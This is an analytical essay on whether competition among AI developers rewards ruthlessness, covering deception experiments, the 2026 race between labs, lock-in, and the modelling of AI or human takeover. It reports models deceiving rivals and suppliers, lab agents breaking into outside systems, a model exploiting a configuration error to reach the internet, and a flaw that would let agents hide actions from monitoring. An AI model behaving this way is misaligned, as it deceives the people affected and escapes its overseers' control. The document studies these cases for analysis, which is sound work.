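An older case raises the same difficulty. Meta trained its Diplomacy system CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) describes how CICERO, playing as France, nevertheless plotted with Germany to trick England. CICERO won by a wide margin, and the paper attributes part of that success to its deception. Measuring how large a part would require comparing CICERO with an equally skilful version that kept its word.

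*Evolving Deception* (2026) made a comparison of this kind with bidding agents, telling some that they could deceive and giving others no instruction about it. GPT-5 deceived more when given permission, but this didn't help it win. In longer negotiations, one group of strong models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it. Most agents deceived even without permission, so the experiment tested the effect of additional deception rather than of honesty. For agents that revise their own methods, the paper reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion in its subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*.

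AI agents can become more generous even when selection rewards selfishness. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which each agent started with 10 units of a resource. Agents took turns as donor and recipient, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. After each game, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Everyone ends up with more if all agents give freely, but the stingiest member of a generous group has the best chance of surviving. Under this same rule, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and groups of GPT-4o agents did not, because the developers had made different models.

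### Judging the systems an actor uses

Comparing models of similar ability that differ in honesty can show whether Hendrycks's process is under way in a particular contest. It probably is if the dishonest models keep winning and customers switch to them. Owners still have a real choice if an honest model keeps up, or if a developer can remove a dishonest model's deception with little loss of performance. Comparing how a model behaves when its rivals are scrupulous and when they are not can show whether competition itself makes it behave worse.

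The instructions matter a great deal. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, and Vallinder and Hughes told theirs that only the best half would survive. A model may treat such an instruction as permission to bluff, as a poker player would. Rerunning the same contest with an order to obey the law would show how much of the ruthlessness the original instruction caused.

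Models may also recognise a simulation. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs raised this problem in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises. A model that lies to a simulated customer may have worked out that nobody will be hurt, or it may lie to real customers too. A model that behaves well may have noticed that someone is testing it. Andon Labs has therefore given AI agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

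Short games exaggerate the value of betrayal because the victim has no time to respond, as Gemini's single sweep shows. Even a simulated year leaves out the police, lawsuits and reputations that last for decades. It also leaves out the chance to win a decisive lead.

With only a few runs, luck can also look like a pattern. The Arena usually runs each line-up of models four times, and if two models are equally good, one or the other will win at least three of the four runs 62.5% of the time. Results also go out of date quickly when a company releases several models a year that behave very differently, so the most useful test is of the version the actor is using, with the instructions the actor gives it.

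## What the race between AI companies has rewarded so far

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, although its competitors were close behind. People can cite these two decisions for opposite views on whether the race punishes restraint.

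### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of a company losing business over its principles is Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic publicly insisted on limits. On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to bar its contractors from using Claude.

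Anthropic sued in two courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader law that covers risks from "any person", not only from an adversary.

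Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the exclusion order to Anthropic's refusal to accept one contract term, not to its public statements about safety. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which neither court found. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns contractors that using Anthropic's models remains legally risky in the meantime.

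So far Anthropic seems to have lost little. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Other companies that work for the Pentagon could have dropped Claude too, yet Anthropic's revenue from April to June was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on the night Anthropic's talks collapsed, and said the agreement contained similar limits. Some of the public sided with Anthropic, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

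The ruling may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had thousands of other customers. A company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

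### Pauses and promises

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing development and releases over security and alignment concerns. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

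In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

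In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry had to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

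| 2026 | What happened | Stated reason | Visible cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Pausing alone makes little sense if rivals race ahead | Criticism, but no clear loss of business | OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025 |
| February–March | Anthropic kept its limits on military use | Opposition to some surveillance and autonomous weapons | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts | OpenAI signed its own agreement |
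| July | 1,171 employees asked for ways to slow the race | Competition discourages anyone from slowing alone | None | Employees of several rivals signed together |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | Security and alignment | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused riskier training after incidents of its own |
| September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | A later launch | Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace across the industry |
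| September | Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators | Safety has to keep up with capabilities | Little so far | OpenAI promised to do the same |
| September | OpenAI paused its top models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Models went beyond their limits | 11 days of training and a product launch | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Companies should police themselves | None, because nobody can enforce it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed |
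| November | Anthropic delayed its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits on the same day |

Several of the pauses followed accidents in which companies lost control of their own systems. A ruthless owner would have paused too, so these pauses are weak evidence of concern for welfare. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence, because it lost the company a paying customer and didn't protect it from its own product.

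The November delay falls somewhere in between. Amodei said no incident had caused it and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, so the loss will be somewhat less than six weeks' work.

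### Did the less careful companies gain ground?

If the race has rewarded ruthlessness, companies with poor safety records should have gained on the others. The best-known independent grades for safety come from the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. A panel of experts grades companies on criteria including how they test their models and whether they have a plan for controlling AI as capable as people.

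| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Anthropic, the company with the best grades, also grew extremely fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

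OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its finance chief put its annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who said it was close to $70 billion, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four to give an annual rate, is about $67 billion. If both reports are right, Anthropic's revenue rose from a small fraction of OpenAI's to nearly the same amount in two years. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and that it lost ground to OpenAI.

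Anthropic and OpenAI, which shared the best safety grade at the end of 2025, also had better-ranked models than xAI and Meta in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each early that month, the highest scores on its general index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Total revenue isn't useful for this comparison because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

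That is weak evidence against the claim that careless companies have been winning. Excellent engineers can both build better models and test them better, so skill may explain both a company's success and its grades. The grades also depend partly on how much a company publishes about what it does, rather than how well it does it. And even if care had no effect on growth, the best-graded of five companies would have a one in five chance of growing fastest.

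The grades also leave out everyone who never entered the race. Some people refused to build the technology because they thought it too dangerous, and others may have failed to raise money for a slower approach. The most careful people could therefore have been excluded before the grading began. The best grade in the table is a C+, so the panel evidently didn't think any of the companies it graded was very careful.

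A company with a poor safety grade can also profit without making the leading models. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, for up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. A large share of what customers pay Anthropic will therefore go to a rival that had a D for safety. The deal may also give SpaceXAI some influence over Anthropic, which can't easily replace that much computing power.

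While Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plans. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, so Anthropic's customers have a reason to switch. But the quick releases don't prove that Google tested its models badly, because they may have had fewer problems than its rivals' models, which would have given Google less reason to wait.

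### Did careful companies loosen their rules?

The evidence for a pressure effect is better, because companies have described it themselves. After Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

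A company that had grown tired of its promise could also blame competition, because that sounds better than greed. Anthropic's promise cost it little in 2023, when the company had little revenue and dangerous models seemed years away. By 2026, keeping it might have meant giving up billions of dollars. Competition had also become more intense by then, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

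Anthropic's later decisions suggest that competition was at least part of the reason. The company is testing a rule that bars its staff from using a new top model to improve the next one for 14 days after training ends. But Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Alone, Anthropic is willing to accept only about a fifth of the delay it thinks safety requires. The difference is a rough measure of the effect of competitive pressure, though the 14-day rule may just be a first trial.

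The company told investors much the same. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down alone because it believes this would achieve little unless the whole industry did the same. Its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on this process and calls its full form, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised". A company under competitive pressure can sincerely believe that it needs to pursue this process and that the law should limit it.

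OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published on 30 November, says that the September pause set the company back against its competitors. It calls for shared standards so that cautious labs aren't at a disadvantage. One would expect these statements from Polborn's players, who all loosen their restrictions because being the only careful one makes nobody safer, but also from a company that wanted credit for a pause it had to make anyway.

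Competition sometimes raised standards. After Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies gained by matching each other, since neither wanted to look like the one with something to hide. But this measure required little sacrifice, and there is no sign yet that a six-week delay at one company leads to a six-week delay at another.

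### Does safety sell?

Amodei thinks that a responsible company can benefit from its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

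He may be hearing what recruits think he wants to hear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to be hired, which gives them a reason to praise its practices. Rivals might then overestimate how much those practices matter to engineers. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is usually good anyway, because the rivals improve. But if the effect depends on a misunderstanding, it could end when rivals work out that most people came for the pay and the interesting work.

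Employees have influence while companies still need them. According to Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), several industry leaders called for a slowdown in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A chief executive who ignored such people could lose them to a rival, but that would matter less if AI could do their jobs, which is the aim of their research.

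The evidence about customers is weaker. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year before. Most of them probably wanted a model that writes good software. Showing that they were paying for safety would require finding customers who chose Claude over an equally good model at the same price because they trusted Anthropic. People who downloaded Claude during the Pentagon dispute may have had a similar reason, but the app is free, so their downloads don't show that they would pay for safety.

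Critics say that the talk of restraint is empty or self-serving. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get the government to impose rules that small competitors can't afford. If he is right, a policy that sounds considerate is a ruthless way to compete. The charge doesn't fit the proposal very well, because the law would apply only to the leading developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would still have to meet the costs of complying, and by then the leaders would have had years of practice.

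A company can also call for a law without being bound by it until it passes. Ya Libnan notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A company that expected this could call for tough rules without ever having to follow them. Diario TI adds that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop them as it dropped its earlier pledge.

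Anthropic told buyers about the training delay before its shares began trading on 19 November, though the timing looked bad because Amodei explained the delay only 11 days later. The company's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The sale still raised $81.3 billion. Either investors didn't mind losing six weeks, or they thought the delay would protect their money from an accident.

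OpenAI, by contrast, said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That could be an expensive sacrifice, since its main rival now has a huge amount of new money to spend on chips. It could equally have been a sensible business decision, because share prices were unsteady that autumn and several other companies also postponed going public, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or business mattered more.

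### What governments rewarded

The American government mostly encouraged speed. Huamani and Chan list pushback from President Donald Trump among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and profit, and say the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China. The White House's accord of 29 September asks companies for internal controls and outside auditors, but has no legal force. The government is also a customer, and the Pentagon preferred fewer scruples when it excluded a supplier over limits that the supplier thought necessary.

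The United States and China have begun talks on AI. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded this but also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, because he thinks authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a plan for both countries to slow down while the United States stays ahead. In the race models' terms, enmity between the two governments is still high, and a channel for reporting incidents doesn't reduce it much.

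### Reading the next moves

The coming months offer a fairly good natural test. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January 2027, but says it will wait longer if its security isn't good enough. If Google or another rival has overtaken it by then and it still waits, that will be strong evidence that it will accept a real disadvantage for the sake of security. If Anthropic starts on time after a rival's release, with its own security problems unsolved, competition was probably the reason. Testing whether competition selects against caution would then mean checking whether the companies that waited lost customers they couldn't win back.

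A company's changes to its safety rules are more informative than its statements of values. When a company weakens a rule, it is relevant whether rivals had recently gained on it, whether it also weakened that rule when competition was weaker, and who could have stopped the change. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the rules to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the company ever gets far ahead, these arrangements may matter more than how it behaved during the race, when it still needed everyone's goodwill.

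The most open companies are the easiest to mistake for the most careless, because outsiders can find their flaws. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The public learned this from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and similar reports because OpenAI had let the reviewers in. A comparison of two companies' accidents is therefore more useful if it considers how many outsiders were in a position to find them.

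Five or six companies over three years are too few to settle whether ruthlessness wins, especially when one good model can change their ranking in a month. The leaders also differ in talent, money and access to chips, any of which could outweigh a modest advantage from cutting corners. In the earlier race calculation, the more ruthless of two teams won 60% of the time. If the real advantage were that large, the more considerate team would still win 40% of races, so one win by that team would tell us very little.

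## What follows if one actor wins

Once one company or government has a decisive lead, competition stops selecting between actors, and the values the winner holds at that point continue to guide how it uses its power unless it chooses to change them. A modest advantage for ruthless actors during the competition could therefore have effects long after it ends.

Most victories in history did not last. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its neighbours and ended the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when Chinese philosophers argued openly about how to live and govern. Qin relied on harsh punishments and burned books it disliked. It fell after fifteen years, and the next dynasty eventually adopted Confucianism, which remained the official philosophy for most of the following two thousand years. *What is lock-in* notes that the philosopher William MacAskill used this period to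 explain *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can displace the values or institutions in charge. Qin never achieved lock-in, because its subjects could still rebel.

### How AI could make lock-in last

Regimes usually end because the ruler dies, his successors want something else, his supporters rebel or a foreign army arrives. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove most of these causes. A winner could store its values digitally, perhaps as an AI system trained to apply them, and keep many copies. When a new question came up, officials could ask the original system instead of people whose views had drifted. AI soldiers with the same goals wouldn't age or change sides. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for millions, perhaps trillions,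 of years.

An example with invented numbers shows why the copies matter. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and once a year a program compares them all and repairs any that differ from the majority. A single copy would probably go wrong within 70 years. With eleven copies, the record is lost only if six or more go wrong in the same year, and the chance of that in a million years is about 0.04%.

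David Althaus and his co-authors point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that no popular protest brought down Stalin or Mao, who both ruled until they died. Their successors emptied many of the Soviet camps and opened the Chinese economy. A dictator who could live indefinitely through medicine, or run as software, might never have a successor to make such changes.

How long all this would last is uncertain. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, because no detailed technical study supports it. The calculation with eleven copies also assumes that the copies fail independently. Comparing them won't reveal a mistake they all share.

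Values also need interpreting as the world changes. An order to "protect the nation" is fairly clear today, but would be less clear if half the nation's people were software running on computers on another continent. Lock-in also requires a winner who wants it, and a careful winner might not. Still, a regime that lasted 300 years would be permanent for everyone alive when it began, so the worry doesn't depend on a regime lasting trillions of years.

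### One winner or several

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is and how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of four equal rivals. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable as each of them. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Assuming that strength grows in proportion to capability, the leader could outmatch all four together once the doubling time fell below six weeks. So if progress speeds up, a company that is within reach today could be out of reach a year later, even if its lead is still three months.

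The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the moment when the leader tries to disable its rivals. Their model is about AI systems acting on their own, but it applies equally well to companies or states using AI. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, a rival is safe as long as it is less than 27 days behind. Nobody will know these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each with a bell curve. With an average lag of 15 days, their example gives a 0.3% chance of a single winner. If only the average lag changes, the chance rises to 32% at 25 days and 75% at 30 days, so about two weeks of extra delay can make a single winner likely.

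They suspect that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs to find only one hole in a computer system, while the defender has to find that same hole among all the others. With enough money, the defender can close nearly all of them, and the advantage may reverse. More developers would tend to mean shorter lags. Althaus and his co-authors cite forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who put the chance of several powers surviving the arrival of transformative AI at 74%.

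Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several winners would be safer than one. If one contender in ten has good values, there is only a one in ten chance that a single winner will be an ally to everyone else, whereas a large group of winners will almost certainly include some allies. They accept that having many winners could be worse if those winners were endlessly at war.

### The kind of person who seizes power

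Taking over the world by force selects for people who are willing to try and able to succeed. Suppose one powerful person in a hundred is malevolent, meaning extremely narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic or sadistic. If malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to attempt a takeover and twice as likely to succeed when they try, the odds that a successful usurper is malevolent rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. If they are only twice as likely to try and no more likely to succeed, the figure is about 2%. Althaus and his co-authors think malevolent and fanatical people may be only somewhat more likely to attempt coups, and worry mainly about how much worse the result would be if they succeeded.

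Althaus and Tobias Baumann describe that result in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. Malevolent people tend to take bigger risks and make more threats, and nobody could restrain a sadist in permanent control. Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to large disasters is fairly weak. They also list autocrats who seem to have been fairly benevolent, including Kemal Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, so winning power in an autocracy doesn't require sadism.

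Fanatics are a different danger because they may be unselfish, even willing to die for their own people, and still be ruthless towards everyone else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. Most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions.

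That count depends on who qualifies as a fanatic. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology pointed to the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged in the name of freedom. The reply attributed the killings to fanatical anti-communism. That may be right, but explaining more atrocities by liberal states this way makes the 69% more a result of how fanaticism is defined. A government can also do terrible things while its officials consider themselves moderate and sensible.

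Some fanatics want their enemies to suffer, which neither greed nor ambition would explain. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 1,084 people in six countries and counted those who met three conditions: they agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever; they chose "forever" again in a separate question; and they thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and most of these people would surely recoil from torturing anyone themselves. But a winner with obedient AI systems could order torture without having to carry it out or watch it.

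### Would a takeover by AI be worse?

People sometimes support a ruthless human contender because the alternative might be an AI that nobody controls. Davidson (2025) questions that reasoning in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, he argues, while developers try to reward AI models only for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than parents watch a child.

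However, the relevant comparison is between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power, and uncertainty about AI values makes that comparison less favourable to AI. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that people average 0 on a scale of kindness with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6, because the AIs, though kinder on average, include more extreme cases.

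Davidson acknowledges, against his own picture, that whether someone seizes power may depend less on their final aims than on whether they respect laws and other people's authority. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good aims. It would also be less likely than a human to seek revenge. However, developers increasingly train AI on automatically scored tasks, such as programming, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. An AI driven mainly to get things done might fill the world with well-organised projects that are of no use to anybody.

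Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that he and others had earlier concluded the opposite. Davidson's confidence that current models are nice also looks less secure after the vending-machine contests of 2026, in which several models lied to suppliers and broke truces. Neither side has evidence about systems capable of taking over the world. Given this uncertainty, preferring a human to an AI is a poor reason to back someone who would otherwise be unacceptable.

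### Would a secure winner become kinder?

Much cruelty is a means to something else. Leopold's agents took hostages and mutilated people in the Congo because he wanted rubber. A ruler whose machines could make all the rubber he wanted would have had no need to do this. Davidson suggests that someone who already leads the world and has very advanced technology may behave better, because he gains less by mistreating people. This reasoning applies to a winner who did harm only to win, but not to one who enjoys cruelty or can't feel safe. Stalin had beaten all his main rivals by 1930, yet the Great Terror came several years later.

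Kindness may also become easier. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* claims that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering when it saves them trouble. Lorries replaced mules because they worked better, and this ended the beating of mules. Factory farming might end in the same way once meat grown without animals is cheaper. Nobody pays extra for cruelty, but a few people already pay extra for chocolate made without slave labour.

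The history of farming also shows how the argument can fail. Chickens once had to go outside to get enough vitamin D. When scientists learned to make the vitamin, farmers could keep the birds indoors all their lives, which made the easiest way to farm crueller. Americans now slaughter about ten billion farmed land animals a year, roughly thirty for each person, though few of them wish the animals harm. Commenters on the essay add that a future owner of vast computing power might fill his games with conscious characters because that is the easiest way to make them realistic.

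### What 1% for others would be worth

Suppose the winner's resources could support a trillion good lives, and it devotes 1% of those resources to the welfare of others. That would support 10 billion good lives, more than the number of people alive today. It would be far more generous than any charity in history.

The winner spends the other 99% on its own projects, and some of these cause suffering, perhaps because conscious digital workers are slightly cheaper than unconscious ones. Let f be the share it gives to welfare, q the share of the rest that supports lives of suffering, and k how bad each such life is compared with how good a good life is. The balance, as a fraction of the trillion lives, is

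f − (1 − f) × q × k

| Given to others' welfare | Share of the rest that causes suffering | Badness of each suffering life | Balance, in good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1 | +5 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | +0.1 billion |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | −10 billion |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10 | −40 billion |
| 10% | 2% | 1 | +82 billion |
| 10% | 2% | 10 | −80 billion |

If the winner gives away 1% of its resources, the net value becomes negative when about 1% of the rest causes suffering, or about 0.1% if a suffering life is ten times as bad as a good life is good. A winner who gave away nothing but never caused suffering would produce a better outcome than the generous one in the third row. So getting a powerful actor to rule out a few terrible practices may be more valuable than getting it to donate more.

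The same arithmetic applies when bad actors control only a small share of resources. If several powers ended up sharing control of the world and fanatics held 1% of the resources, the fanatics could cause 10 billion lives of suffering by using their whole share for punishment.

These numbers depend on moral assumptions. Someone who thinks creating extra happy people has no value would count much of the gift as worthless, unless it went to people who already existed. Someone else might call even +5 billion a terrible result, because a considerate winner who gave away half of everything would have supported 500 billion good lives.

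### Reflection and bargaining

A winner with no rivals has plenty of time to think, so it might come to regret its aims. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this possibility but doubt that people who reflected carefully would all reach the same values, since they start from different intuitions. They put more hope in trade between people who want different things. If one group wants Earth's forests left alone and another wants as many happy people as possible, the second can build its cities on other planets, and both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that threats could destroy much of the gain from such trade. They also warn that when only a few people hold power, the best moral views may have no supporters among them.

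Trade is therefore a weak safeguard after a takeover, because the losers have nothing left to offer.

Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and fanaticism are the flaws that reflection is least likely to correct, because fanatics treat doubt as a sin and some malevolent people approve of their own malevolence. Fanatics also make poor trading partners, because someone who thinks that unbelievers must not live happily anywhere can't accept a deal that leaves them some of the planets. Reflection might do more for a merely selfish winner, who has no doctrine that forbids him to change his mind.

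### Winning by agreement or by force

Other actors could agree to let one institution control the most powerful AI, perhaps because they feared a war more than they feared each other. The institution would then need the consent of actors who could refuse. If malevolent candidates were half as likely as others to gain that consent, the odds of a malevolent winner would fall from 1:99 to 1:198, or 0.5%, compared with 17% in the harsher of the two takeover cases. The other actors could also insist on limits, such as a ban on torture or a fixed term of office, before giving up the means to enforce them.

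An actor that wins by force gives many people reason to hate it, so it may keep repressing them long after it has won. Trying to win could also provoke an attack. If China believed that an American company was weeks from being able to disarm it, China might bomb the company's data centres first, and the United States might do the same in the reverse case. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts such first strikes among the main risks of aiming for a single centre of power.

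An agreement to share control of AI protects only the people who have to consent to it. Two governments could divide control between them and treat everyone else as badly as they liked, and animals would have no say in any agreement. A considerate actor might also use force to stop something worse, as the Allies did when they occupied Germany in 1945. They later allowed Germany to govern itself again. They could accept this because no single one of them controlled the whole world and West Germany soon became a useful ally.

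### The contest inside the winner

A single centre of power ends competition between actors, but people can still compete to run it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims that such contests often favour malevolent people who are willing to be ruthless. It offers no evidence, but the Soviet Union is an example. The Bolsheviks had beaten their armed opponents by the early 1920s. Stalin then used his control of party appointments to defeat Trotsky, Zinoviev and Bukharin one after another, and later had all three killed. Winning mattered more because there was no other party to join and no other country that a defeated communist could hope to lead.

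Even a small yearly risk of a ruthless takeover would make a considerate winner insecure in the long run. Suppose a benevolent council controls all powerful AI, and each year there is a 1% chance that a ruthless member takes it over for good. The chance of a takeover is 63% after a century and almost 100% after a thousand years. To keep the risk below 10% over a thousand years, the council would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%. If a ruthless ruler would lock himself in while a considerate council left its decisions open to change, control would be more likely to pass from the considerate to the ruthless than the other way.

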